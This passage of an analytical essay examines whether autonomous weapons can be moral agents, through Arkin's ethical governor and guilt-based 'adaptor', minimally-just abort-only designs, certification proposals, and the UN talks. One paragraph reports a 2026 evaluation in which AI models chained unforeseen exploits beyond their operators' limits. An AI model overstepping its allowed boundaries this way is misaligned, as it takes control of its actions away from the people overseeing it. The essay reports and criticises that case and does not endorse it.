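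Robillard's argument also gives engineers a reason not to aim for the higher grades of moral agency. Moral agency might make a weapon a better judge of targets, but a weapon that was a genuine agent might also have rights or interests. Switching it off, reprogramming it or making it fight our wars like a conscript could then seriously wrong it.

His claim that there is no third possibility is harder to defend. He expects an agent to respond to moral reasons and to be able to bear responsibility and have rights or interests. But something can have one of these capacities without the others. An animal, for example, can have interests but cannot be blamed. He also says that a weapon would be responsible in proportion to its autonomy, which allows for degrees. His main conclusion still holds, though, because he can say that people are responsible for whatever part of a decision the machine cannot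 be responsible for.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion about language models. He draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom asserting something means taking on a commitment that others can challenge. Someone who cannot back up an assertion loses standing and bears the consequences. Fenoglio argues that when a person talks with a language model, only the person is in this position. The user can reject a wrong answer, but the model has not broken a commitment, because it never made one. A more capable model is easier to mistake for someone who makes commitments, but it still makes none.

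He applies this to lethal weapons, whose sensors, classifiers and triggers run processes within limits that people have set. The ethical questions therefore concern how people delegate authority and supervise its use. He thinks calling such a weapon an autonomous agent is dangerous because it hides the people who designed, authorized, deployed and tolerated it.

If Fenoglio is right, no test of a weapon's behaviour could show that it had become a moral agent. Tests measure capacities, but he holds that moral standing depends on having a place in a human practice of giving reasons and answering for them. He leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a place. Robillard concedes that a machine's learning algorithms might instead one day make its decisions truly its own.

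### Rules for a narrow job

Even an instrument can have safeguards. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Navy's Office of Naval Research, wanted a battlefield robot that would break the laws of war and the rules of engagement less often than human soldiers do, even if it did not always do the right thing. They thought this standard was low but very important.

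Two features of military work seemed to make it easier to program morality into a robot. Engineers who build a robot for general use have to ask whose morality to give it, but an American military robot would follow the American military's own code. The first armed robots would also each do one kind of job, such as patrolling a border or using force within a carefully limited battlefield. For operations like these, Lin and colleagues thought it would be enough at first to program in the laws of war and the rules of engagement instead of a complete morality, so designers would not have to settle disputes about ethical theory.

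They did not think fixed rules would be enough for long, because robots would need functional morality in situations their designers had not anticipated. Rules can fail even when every machine obeys them. In an example that Lin and colleagues take from discussions of Asimov's laws, a criminal has one robot place dynamite, a second attach a cord and a third light it. None of the robots knows that it is helping to hurt anyone. Drones that divided up finding, tracking and firing at a target could have the same problem.

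Lin and colleagues recommended that, for the foreseeable future, designers combine programmed rules with machine learning to give a robot a "virtuous partial character", and that the robot be used only in situations which that character can handle. Someone has to choose those situations, so a commander has to judge more before sending out a robot that can judge less for itself.

### A weapon that can only refuse

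Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, require even less of the machine. They propose "minimally-just" AI, which would prevent some attacks but never choose one. People select the target and send its details to the weapon. The weapon's software then examines the area the attack would affect. If it detects a protected object or behaviour that the planners did not expect there, it overrides the order and follows a fail-safe instruction, such as crashing into empty ground. Its list of protected things includes symbols such as the red cross, protected sites, and signals of surrender.

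The software does not estimate whether civilian harm would be excessive. Galliott and Scholz contrast it with Arkin's ethical governor, which tries to work out everything that is permissible. They consider the governor the most advanced prototype of such a "maximally-just" system. They argue that a machine with more to interpret has more chances to make a fatal mistake. Their own device would be only an implicit ethical agent on Moor's scale.

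A device that can only cancel attacks cannot start one by mistake. Suppose commanders would otherwise carry out 100 strikes, and in 4 of them an ambulance has unexpectedly entered the target area. If the software detects 3 of the 4 ambulances and raises false alarms in 6 of the other 96 strikes, it cancels 9 strikes, 6 of them lawful. The army still hits one ambulance, but it would have hit that one without the software too.

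This comparison assumes that commanders order the same strikes with the software as without it. If they trusted it enough to attack in riskier places, ambulances might enter the target area in 20 strikes out of 100. The software would miss 5 of them, and the army would hit more ambulances than before.

Under the proposal, a commander in Arkin's convoy case would choose the convoy as the target, consider the hospital and the apartment building on her map, and judge the attack lawful. The drone would then check the area the blast would reach.

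| What the drone finds there | What it does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An ambulance marked with a red crescent has joined the convoy | Aborts | The symbol is protected, and the commander did not expect it |
| Soldiers climb out of a truck with their hands up | Aborts, if it recognises the gesture | Surrender is a protected behaviour |
| The edge of the hospital's car park | Attacks | The commander already took it into account |
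| A red cross that enemy soldiers have painted on an ammunition truck | Aborts | The drone cannot tell that the symbol is false |
| The taxi | Attacks | It has no protected symbol and is not a protected site |

Misusing the red cross in this way is a war crime, and Galliott and Scholz expect some fighters to try it. They suggest that armies check suspicious markings with the Red Cross. Once planners know that a symbol is false, the symbol is no longer unexpected and need not stop a later attack. The weapon would also keep a log for investigators.

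Enemies could also try to fool the recogniser. In one experiment, researchers put marks resembling ordinary wear on a stop sign, and a neural network classified it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed sign every time. Galliott and Scholz answer that another team repeated the test with software that had to find the sign in a whole scene rather than a cropped picture, and this software always recognised it. They accept that the question needs more research and want states to share images and code so that engineers can test such systems in realistic conditions.

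The taxi is a more serious problem for the proposal because better recognition would not solve it. The drone could identify the taxi perfectly and still attack, since taxis are not on the list. If designers added all civilian vehicles to the list, the drone would abort whenever a taxi was close enough to the convoy, even if the trucks were carrying missiles that would kill hundreds of people the next day. Humanitarian law does not require this, because it permits civilian harm that is not excessive. Enemy commanders could also protect their convoys by parking a taxi next to each one. Either way, the designers replace the judgement of proportionality with a fixed answer for every taxi.

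In Galliott and Scholz's design, a person has already chosen the target, so the weapon is not autonomous under the ICRC's definition, and it is easy to say that people decide. Engineers could give the same ability to refuse to a weapon that finds its own targets, but the refusal would then check the machine's selection instead of a person's.

### Certification in place of last-minute control

Many campaigners want every weapon to remain under "meaningful human control". Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) that this phrase is too vague to be useful. She also argues that the last moments before an attack are often a bad time for a person to decide.

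She gives an example from 1994, when American F-15 pilots were enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq. They mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a surveillance aircraft had given the helicopters permission to enter the zone, but the controller on the same aircraft who was talking to the pilots did not know this. One investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the deaths. People were in control throughout, but they had little time and poor information.

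Cummings therefore proposes "meaningful human certification", which has two layers. In the first, senior people certify that a target is legitimate and set the conditions under which it remains so. In the second, the weapon's makers and military buyers certify that the weapon can identify and attack such a target better than a human would in similar circumstances. The weapon must also respond better to unexpected events and follow the rules of engagement. Cummings would also end American weapons manufacturers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

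In her view, Tomahawk cruise missiles already meet this standard for buildings and other fixed, well-mapped targets. She thought no weapon that used machine learning to find moving targets could meet it in 2019, because computer vision made gross errors when familiar vehicles appeared in unusual positions, such as a bus lying on its side. Vision systems have improved, so that judgment may be out of date, but the standard does not depend on it. If autonomous weapons proved superior, she thinks armies would have a duty to use them.

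Certification gives people more time to decide, but they can still be wrong. In 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. Planners relying on faulty maps had meant to hit a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. Cummings acknowledges that this was a failure at the first layer, though she thinks it was at least clear who was accountable.

The second layer requires a measure of "better than a human". *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* criticises the assumption that reliability is a simple measure that is easy to derive. A drone might recognise trucks better than pilots do in a desert but worse in a town, and it might make fewer mistakes overall but more that kill children. The weapon's own abilities also still matter under Cummings's proposal. To respond to unexpected events in a town better than a good officer does, a drone would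 need to cope with something like the taxi, so its certificate would have to cover much of what the grading schemes try to describe.

### What official rules measure

Governments have mostly written rules about human control without asking what degree of moral agency a weapon has. The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, but it calls for realistic testing and requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

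The Red Cross wants stricter rules, but these do not mention moral agency either. In November 2026, it urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest, as the Turkish news outlet Anews reported. The proposed ban on targeting people would apply equally to a mine and to a machine with an adult human's understanding. The American directive, by contrast, could permit a weapon with no moral capacities if commanders kept enough control over its use.

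According to Anews, the UN human rights office has questioned whether machines can make the complex assessments that humanitarian law requires. This concern is more directly about the machine itself, but a state could address it by leaving those assessments to people.

States have been discussing international rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under a 1980 convention that restricts mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons. In 2026 the convention's expert group reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument but did not settle its legal status. Before the convention's Review Conference in November, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, but the proposal failed. The convention works by consensus, so any country can block an agreement.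 CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

The conference ended on 21 November with a new mandate for the expert group. During 2027 and 2028 the group will develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures, and in 2028 it is due to recommend whether the instrument should be binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. A month before the conference, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations. The disagreement in Geneva was over whether existing law is enough or new binding rules are needed, and neither side's position depends on the moral agency of machines.

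In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, rejected Pentagon demands over its AI safeguards. The dispute concerned military uses of AI, including surveillance and autonomous weapons. Fenoglio treats it as a dispute about human oversight, not about the intentions of machines.

### Who decided about the taxi?

It is not always clear what a person has decided when she uses an autonomous weapon. In the convoy case, the commander might have chosen that particular convoy. She might have approved attacks on any enemy convoy in the kill zone, without choosing this one. Or she might have approved attacks on whatever a trained recogniser classed as an enemy vehicle, even though she could not say exactly what it would accept.

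Alex Leveringhaus (2018), in *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?*, argues that autonomous weapons are best seen as carrying out targeting decisions their programmers have already made. This fits a munition that attacks radars from a stored list, but it is less convincing for a drone whose engineers trained it on thousands of pictures and were surprised by what it attacked.

Fenoglio calls surprising machine behaviour "unsupervised execution, not autonomy". He discusses a security evaluation in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models, pursuing a narrow benchmark objective, chained exploits that nobody had foreseen and went beyond the limits their operators had intended. In his view, the models adopted no goal of their own; people had set the objective, permissions and boundary, and people had to answer for the breach. He accepts that a machine can act too fast for anyone to control it as it runs,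 but regards this as a failure of human design.

This shows that people are answerable for what happened, but not that they decided it. A dog's owner may have to pay when the dog bites the postman, although she never decided that it should. The difference matters in war because of the rule of proportionality. If nobody considered the taxi driver, nobody judged whether his death would be excessive, even if the commander later accepts full responsibility for it.

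Defenders of the view can reply that people decide to take the risk. A gunner who shells a crossroads does not know exactly who will be there when the shell lands, but we still say he decided to fire. In a chapter for *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Leveringhaus concludes that some prominent objections to autonomous weapons fail to show that these weapons differ morally from more established ones.

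The commander can sometimes calculate the risk. Suppose she expects, from traffic records and tests, that a civilian vehicle will be inside the blast area in 1 attack out of 10, and that the drone will fail to detect it in 1 out of 5 of those cases. Her chance of hitting a civilian vehicle is then 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 1 in 50. She can weigh this risk against the value of stopping the convoy and defend her choice afterwards, none of which requires the drone to be a moral agent.

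However, she can weigh the risk only if she has good reason to trust the two figures. If the recogniser works less well in rain, or if taxi drivers have started sheltering beside army trucks, she no longer knows how much danger she is accepting on their behalf. Leveringhaus raises a similar concern at the end of his chapter, where he says he thinks autonomous weapons are problematic at present because they are not predictable enough. Lin and colleagues add that whether a risk is acceptable depends on its size, but also on who bears it and whether they gave informed consent. The taxi driver gave no consent, but he would not have consented to the gunner's shell either, so this objection applies to much of war.

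Unlike the shell, which has no camera and cannot be called back, the drone may have the taxi in plain view and have time to turn away. An average of 1 in 50 was a reasonable estimate before take-off, but it is a poor basis for firing once the taxi is visible. Under the rule of precaution, a pilot who saw the taxi would have to take it into account.

A commander can deal with this without giving the drone any moral judgement. She can have a person look at the pictures before the drone fires, program it to abort whenever it detects a civilian vehicle, or use it only where there are no civilians. Each option has drawbacks. For example, having a person check the pictures requires a radio link that the enemy can jam, and aborting may let a convoy escape. If she uses none of these options, she is relying on the drone to judge what to do about the taxi, so its ability to make that judgement matters.

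## The view that explicit ethical reasoning is enough

If a drone has to judge the taxi without help, it needs a way to apply the law to what its sensors detect. Ronald Arkin thinks engineers can provide this by encoding the laws of war and the rules of engagement as constraints, and having the weapon check every attack against them before firing. Such a machine would have no consciousness or free will, and nobody could sensibly blame it, but Arkin thinks it would still be fit to fight if it obeyed the law more often than soldiers do.

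### A standard that soldiers set

Arkin's argument starts with soldiers who kill civilians or prisoners out of fear, anger or a wish to avenge a friend. A machine has none of these motives, and it has no life to protect. Don Howard (2023), in *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, points out that a soldier in doubt may be right to shoot in self-defence, while a robot can hold its fire. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, also expect technical advantages, because a weapon could carry more kinds of sensor than a person has, process the readings faster and combine data from many vantage points.

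The advantage of having nobody at risk does not depend on ethical reasoning, or even on autonomy. The pilot of a remotely controlled drone is in no danger either and can also wait. Critics reply that distance dulls a pilot's moral sense, and one of Howard's engineering students answered that this was a reason to remove the pilot. Howard himself doubts that distance has this effect, because drone crews often watch a target for hours, sometimes while he is with his wife and children, and they suffer high rates of combat stress.

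Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes mainly from a US Army mental health team, which surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq in 2006.

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that all non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 55% | 40% |
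| Had damaged or destroyed Iraqi property unnecessarily | 9% | 12% |
| Had hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 4% | 7% |
| Had faced an ethical situation without knowing how to respond | 28% | 31% |

Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated non-combatants, which fits Arkin's explanation. But the same was true of troops who had seen heavy combat, so anger may not be the whole cause. Most of the answers concern attitudes, and the misconduct in the table consists of blows and damage to property. The survey did not measure how often troops killed civilians unlawfully. Some troops may also have hidden their misconduct, so the true figures may be higher.

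The survey could not show how a machine would compare with soldiers. Suppose that soldiers at a checkpoint wrongly kill someone in 3 of every 1,000 encounters, twice from fear or anger and once because they mistake a civilian for a fighter. A robot would avoid the two deaths caused by fear or anger. But if it mistook a civilian for a fighter in 4 of every 1,000 encounters, it would kill more innocent people than the soldiers did.

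Many people also want a robot to meet a higher standard than this. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), a final report to the US Army, summarises a separate survey of opinion about lethal robots. Of the respondents, 66 per cent favoured higher ethical standards for a robot than for a soldier, and 56 per cent objected to autonomous robots taking human life. The typical respondent was a young American or Western European man with a positive attitude to robots, so these figures are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

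### How the governor works

Arkin calls the software that checks attacks the ethical governor, after James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines running within safe bounds. It sits between the weapons and the rest of the drone's software, which finds targets and proposes attacks. The governor handles each proposed attack in four steps.

1. It turns sensor readings and mission data into logical statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". It also checks that the drone has identified the target with enough certainty. The commander's side sets the required level before the mission.
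2. It checks the prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If the attack would violate any of them, the governor blocks it.
3. It checks the obligations, which come from the rules of engagement. At least one of them must require the attack.
4. It searches through the available weapons and release positions for a way to destroy the target without causing more civilian harm than the target's importance allows. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

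If F₁, F₂ and so on are the statements that would make an attack forbidden, and O₁, O₂ and so on are the statements that would make it obligatory, the second and third steps require

(not F₁ and not F₂ and …) and (O₁ or O₂ or …).

A prohibition therefore always defeats an obligation, and the drone holds its fire when no rule applies. When the governor blocks an attack, it reports the responsible constraint to the operator so that people can replan. If a target has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight, the drone notifies friendly forces so that they can take a prisoner.

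Arkin made these choices, and an army could make different ones. Howard notes that engineers could just as easily make "fire" the default.

### The convoy, with numbers

Arkin's example of a convoy near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi shows how these steps work, here with invented numbers. The drone calculates a 95 per cent probability that the convoy is an enemy convoy, and the commander requires 90 per cent. The convoy is inside the kill zone, and the rules of engagement require the drone to engage enemy convoys. The drone carries a bomb, a missile and a gun. The governor considers only options with at least an even chance of destroying the convoy.

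| Option | Chance of destroying the convoy | Prohibition | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb, position A | 90% | Would damage the hospital | Not calculated |
| Bomb, position B | 90% | None | 0.1 × 40 = 4, in the apartment building |
| Bomb, position C | 90% | None | 1, the taxi driver |
| Missile, best position | 60% | None | 0.2, the taxi driver |
| Gun | 2% | None | Not calculated |

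The commander has also entered a number for the convoy's military importance. The governor allows up to one expected civilian death at level 2 and none at level 1.

Suppose she has entered level 2. The governor starts with the most effective weapon, the bomb. It rules out position A because of the hospital and finds that C would kill fewer civilians than B. One expected death is within the limit, so it permits the attack, and the drone bombs the convoy and kills the driver.

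Now suppose she has entered level 1, perhaps because the trucks are empty. Even at its best position, the bomb would still take one life, which is too many, so the governor checks the missile. Its 0.2 expected deaths are also too many. The gun is too weak to count, so no weapons remain. The governor blocks the attack and the drone flies on.

The taxi is the same in both runs. Whether the driver lives depends on a number that someone entered before take-off and a table that converts it into a tolerable number of deaths. Arkin's own simulation of the case had the same result as the first run. The governor found a release position that spared both buildings, and it permitted the attack although anyone in the taxi might die.

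In the first run, the governor never evaluated the missile, because the prototype's search moves to a weaker weapon only if the stronger one would exceed the limit on harm. The missile would have cut the driver's risk of death from certainty to one in five, but also reduced the chance of success from 90 to 60 per cent. The principle of double intention, which Arkin says the search follows, requires attackers to accept costs to spare civilians, and a lower chance of destroying a few trucks is such a cost.

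Engineers could make the governor compare all the weapons. They would then have to decide how much military success a driver's life is worth, and neither the law nor the sensor data contains that figure.

### Guilt, responsibility and the override

The governor acts before an attack, and a second component, the ethical adaptor, acts afterwards. The adaptor keeps a running score that Arkin and colleagues call guilt, though they stress that the robot feels nothing. After each attack, the drone compares the harm it caused with the harm it predicted, and the score rises if the actual harm was significantly worse. Criticism from operators can also raise the score. The adaptor disables each type of weapon once the score passes that weapon's threshold, which is lowest for the most destructive weapons.

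The calculation adapts a psychological model of when people feel guilty. In simplified form, it is

guilt added = a × (sum of each kind of harm × its weight),

where *a* falls as the mission becomes more important. The full formula also subtracts a threshold set for each robot, which the worked example leaves out. In that example, an unmanned helicopter bombs an enemy unit, expecting no civilian harm. Two civilians die and the blast badly damages a building. Each civilian death has a weight of 1, excess civilian deaths have a weight of 50, and excess structural damage has a weight of 25. The mission is of medium importance, so *a* is 0.75, and the score rises by

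0.75 × [(2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75.

The adaptor disables the bombs. In the second kill zone, the helicopter uses a missile instead and again kills more civilians than expected. The score reaches its maximum of 100, and the adaptor disables every weapon. The helicopter may still fly reconnaissance. The score can't fall during the mission unless an operator overrides it.

Arkin and colleagues chose these numbers arbitrarily and warn against using them in a real system, but the structure of the calculation is more revealing. Deaths beyond those the drone predicted add far more to the score than the deaths themselves, and harm it predicted correctly does not trigger the calculation at all. In the convoy case, the governor expected to kill the taxi driver, so his death would add nothing to the score unless a person complained. Any friendly casualty has infinite weight and locks every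 weapon at once.

Guilt is therefore too strong a word for this mechanism. A soldier who knew that she would kill the driver might feel guilty precisely because she knew. The adaptor responds to bad predictions, so it is better described as a safety lock. It is a sensible one, because a drone whose estimates have just failed should not go on using its largest bomb. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hopes to add compassion, empathy and remorse to robots for other uses, such as care of the elderly. For war, he and his colleagues argue that a robot already shows compassion if it obeys the law, because the law protects civilians and the wounded.

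Before a mission, the responsibility advisor tells the operator who will be responsible for the robot's use of force. The governor's procedure requires that someone has accepted this responsibility before any attack can go ahead. Operators can also override the system, and Arkin and colleagues would let them unlock weapons that the adaptor has disabled if they explicitly take responsibility and submit to an external review. Howard adds that the robot would warn an operator who was about to commit a war crime.

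A warning and a record may deter some operators, but the override still lets a frightened or vengeful person make the decision, which Arkin built the machine to prevent. In his opinion survey, 59 per cent of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have a right to refuse an unethical order, but a robot has that right only in a weak sense if a person can override its refusal.

### What was built

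Arkin's group built working versions of the governor, the adaptor and the advisor, and ran them in MissionLab, its own software for planning and simulating robot missions. Communications of the ACM reported that the US Army had funded the work with a three-year grant of $300,000, and that it was unclear when, if ever, the Defense Department would use the system.

In another simulated scenario, loosely based on a real event, enemy soldiers gather for a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The drone identifies the soldiers and proposes an attack, but the governor blocks it because one of its prohibitions is on attacking targets near a cultural landmark.

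These demonstrations show that the logic runs as its designers intended. They do not test whether a drone could tell a funeral from an ambush, because the simulation supplied the facts. Arkin and colleagues assume that machines will eventually identify targets accurately despite the confusion of battle, but acknowledged in 2012 that this was beyond the state of the art in most situations. The scenarios also did not compare the governor with soldiers, which would be necessary to test Arkin's hypothesis. He called the original design "very preliminary" in a passage that Schneier on Security's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008) reproduces. In later work, Arkin and colleagues use the convoy case to illustrate a method of scoring how ready a weapon is for a particular use.

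In October 2015, an American aircraft destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Howard argues that a drone with Arkin's design would not have fired, because its constraints would have included the hospital's coordinates. However, the US military's investigation found that the crew had taken off in a hurry without the list of protected sites, and a drone that took off without the list would also have lacked the coordinates. Such a drone could have been safer if engineers had made it refuse to launch without the list, or if it had recognised the hospital by its markings.

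### An explicit agent, or a longer list?

A cash machine would still be an implicit ethical agent even if it had ten thousand rules. The governor differs because it derives its verdict from rules that it stores as separate statements, each with a note of where the rule came from. If someone changes a rule, the verdict changes without further programming.

Winfield makes a similar claim about his own robot. It simulates the consequences of each action open to it, then chooses one using built-in rules for minimising harm. He calls it an "ethical zombie" because it can't choose its rules or justify its decisions afterwards. He still places it in Moor's explicit grade because it compares consequences and applies ethical rules to them. The governor does much the same when it searches over release positions.

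Opponents of this view can appeal to Cave and colleagues' test, which is based on how hard the ethical problem is for the machine. The governor's prohibitions pose almost no ethical problem, because it only has to check whether certain statements are true. Arkin told an interviewer for Robohub that the logic "doesn't have to be deep", since in many cases the rules are so explicit. The search is computationally harder. But when the convoy case becomes morally difficult and the governor must weigh the driver's life against a few trucks, it looks up an answer that a person wrote beforehand.

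So the governor barely reaches the explicit grade. Arkin could accept this, since his argument depends on how well the weapon performs. But he should then be equally willing to accept a weapon that obeyed the law just as well without explicit ethical reasoning.

### Who sets the governor?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias thinks the name "governor" is misleading. In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), he argues that Arkin's governor involves a clash of interests that Watt's did not. The owner of a steam engine wants it to run at a safe speed, but an army wants to win, and Arkin's governor is meant to prevent some of the attacks that might help it win. The people who design and operate the governor therefore have a reason to weaken it. Matthias concludes that this makes effective control impossible.

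Matthias developed the point in an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*. He says that military officials write the rules of engagement in secret and that only a small group of developers can read the code, which excludes even the enemy, who has an obvious interest in being treated morally. He would require the moral software to have public code, democratic approval and independent designers.

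"Impossible" is too strong, because armies have the same interest in winning when they train soldiers, and many soldiers still learn to obey the law. Armies also have reasons to want that obedience, including discipline and the hope that the enemy will treat prisoners well. But a recruit arrives with a conscience that the army did not give her, while the governor has only what its makers put in. That difference is a good reason for independent inspection, even if the inspectors have to work in secret.

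Matthias also claimed in the interview that the rules of engagement contradict one another. He cited a set from the Kosovo conflict that Arkin reproduces in his book. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects from attack, while another, as Matthias reads it, makes any aircraft in enemy airspace, including an airliner, a legitimate target. The governor checks prohibitions first, so it would block the attack if engineers encoded the first rule as a prohibition and the drone recognised the airliner. It could also handle two conflicting prohibitions, by holding fire, but it can't detect that a rule is badly written.

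Matthias's deeper objection is to the idea that a governor can be ethical at all. A steam governor measures deviations from a set speed and corrects them. Arkin's design treats an ethical action as a similar reference point and suppresses whatever departs from it. Matthias argues that this leaves out conscience and dissent, which he considers central to morality and which let a moral agent decide that the reference point is wrong.

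The governor fits this description. It can block an attack but cannot question its own rules. If commanders raised the tolerable number of civilian deaths from one to fifty, it would enforce the new limit just as strictly. Arkin might welcome this, because an army would not want each drone to revise the law for itself. That is a reasonable reply, but it means that any dissent has to come from the people around the machine, who need to see its limits and be able to object to them before it takes off.

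### Following a law and conforming to one

Kevin Schieman, who teaches at the US Military Academy, accepts Arkin's claim that a law-abiding weapon could reduce avoidable harm. But in *LAWS and the Law* (2024), he argues that following the law is much harder than it looks. People do it so easily that they overlook the skill involved. Even soldiers who break the law usually understand what it requires.

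One of the three difficulties he describes is that legal rules vary in kind and in generality. Some require a specific action in a specific situation, while others are as broad as a moral principle, and the law contains permissions as well as prohibitions. The governor handles part of this variety by labeling each rule as a prohibition or an obligation and treating the two differently, but it has no comparable way to handle differences in breadth.

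The second difficulty is vague language. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires forces at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. What this rule requires depends almost entirely on the word "reasonable", whose meaning depends on social norms. The governor can only apply such a word after engineers have replaced it with something measurable. In the funeral scenario, they turned the law's protection of cultural property into a ban on attacking targets near a landmark. That is stricter than the law, which does not forbid every attack on soldiers near a cemetery. Somebody also had to decide what distance counts as near, and the drone applies the resulting rule whether or not it is a good one.

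The third is that people have to read rules together. The 1907 Hague Regulations prohibit killing an enemy "treacherously", which lawyers have generally understood as a ban on assassination, though the text does not mention it. Schieman's most telling example concerns the legal protection of vehicles that display the red cross or red crescent. In some campaigns, rules of engagement have allowed soldiers to fire on unmarked civilian vehicles, even ones that seemed to be giving medical care. These vehicles lacked the symbol, and fighters had used similar ones to recover weapons from battlefields. But the protection exists so that the wounded can get treatment, and that purpose also applies to an unmarked van full of casualties.

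If a governor were forbidden to attack marked ambulances but required to attack vehicles removing weapons, its decision about a marked van would depend entirely on how engineers had defined the second group. A good officer would ask what each rule was for, and might watch the van longer to see whether its crew loaded stretchers or rifles.

Schieman considers the objection to his own argument that a weapon may not need to follow the law in this full sense, as long as its behaviour conforms to it. He has some sympathy with this objection, which is the best defence of Arkin. For example, a car's automatic brakes protect a pedestrian whether or not the car understands the traffic code.

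Schieman questions how anyone could rely on such conformity. A machine that learned from examples of lawful attacks might learn a rule close to the ban on targeting civilians, such as "do not target civilians, other things being equal". The difference might show only in a case unlike the examples, after someone had died. He adds that learning systems tend to fail when circumstances change. This fairly described many systems when he wrote, and engineers have improved them since, but it is still a problem to know which rule a system has learned.

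This objection is weaker against the governor than against a learning machine, because anyone with access can read the governor's rules. The doubt is instead about the statements the rules apply to, such as "this building is a hospital." The rule against attacking a hospital may be clear while the software that detects hospitals has learned from pictures and nobody knows exactly what it looks for.

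### Would the theories approve?

Arkin draws on two moral traditions. The prohibitions express rights that people have whatever the consequences, while the search for the least harmful attack is utilitarian. The philosopher Ryan Tonkens has argued that, to be consistent, machine ethicists must build into a machine a moral theory that permits them to build it. He thinks Kant's ethics would forbid building a machine based on it. To be moral in Kant's sense, the machine would have to be a free and rational being, and its makers would have created it merely to serve their purposes.

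This does not count against the governor, which is neither free nor rational in Kant's sense, though it would count against a far more capable weapon. The test is more troublesome for the utilitarian half of the design. A utilitarian has to count all the consequences of introducing these weapons, including any effect on how often states go to war. In Arkin's opinion survey, 69 per cent of respondents thought that robots would make wars easier to start. Suppose robots reduced civilian deaths in each war by 30 per cent but led to 50 per cent more wars of the same size. Total civilian deaths would rise by 5 per cent (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05). Nobody knows the real numbers, and opinions in a survey are poor evidence for them. Still, a search that minimises deaths within one attack does not show whether utilitarianism supports the weapon.

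### Weapons that learn good habits

Howard accepts the old objection that nobody can write a rule for every contingency. He regards Arkin's design as a starting point that is useful for simple tasks. He proposes the kind of hybrid that Wallach and Allen favour. Engineers would keep the rules and add neural networks, trained on many cases until the machine had stable habits that resemble virtues.

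Arkin objects that nobody can see inside what such a machine has learned. It could not reconstruct its reasons for a decision, an ability he considers a minimum requirement for a moral machine, and its operators could not reliably predict what it would do. Howard answers that people are unpredictable too, and that when asked to justify a moral choice they often make up a reason afterwards, so he sees no grounds for demanding more of robots. He also expects research on explaining neural networks to produce similar justifications.

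This reply weakens part of the case for robots. Arkin promised a weapon more dependable than a soldier, so saying that it would be as hard to predict as one is a weak defence. Investigators trying to prevent the next death would also learn little from an invented justification. A flaw in a trained network could spread further than a soldier's bad habit, which affects only what that soldier does, because an army may copy the network into a thousand drones.

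Others object that people disagree about which morality to teach. Howard welcomes moral diversity among robots in general. A care robot in Saudi Arabia, for example, might rightly have different habits about touching patients than one in Europe. He thinks war is easier, because most states have accepted the Geneva Conventions. But states can accept a treaty and still disagree about what counts as excessive harm. Someone would have to label the training cases, and a drone trained on one army's past strikes would learn that army's view of how many civilian deaths are acceptable to destroy a convoy.

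Howard also thinks that how much discrimination a weapon needs depends on its task. Britain's Brimstone missile, fired into a defined area, may need only to tell tanks from passenger vehicles. A robot sentry at a checkpoint would have to understand much more of what people were doing. On this view, the case for learned habits is stronger for the sentry than for the missile, and the sentry is also more likely to make mistakes about people.

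Engineers could limit the danger by letting the learned habits cancel attacks but never authorise them, as in Galliott and Scholz's design. In the convoy case, the governor would still rule out the hospital, and the learned part might cancel an attack that the governor would allow even though it would kill the taxi driver. But the drone could not correct a rule that was too strict, which is one of the things Howard wants moral learning to do.

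## The view that only a full moral agent may decide to kill

Some philosophers hold that only something that can judge and act as a moral agent may decide to kill a person. They would object to letting Arkin's governor choose whom to kill even if it never misread a scene or misapplied the laws of war, because it would not understand what it means to kill someone. On their view, a machine would have to be at or near the top of Moor's scale to make that decision.

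Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) give two arguments for this view in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. They thought most existing objections to autonomous weapons either depended on faults that engineers might fix, such as poor target recognition, or applied equally to driverless cars. They wanted objections that would still hold however good the technology became.

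### Judgement without a code

The first argument is that moral judgement cannot be turned into a code. *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015) sets it out in three steps.

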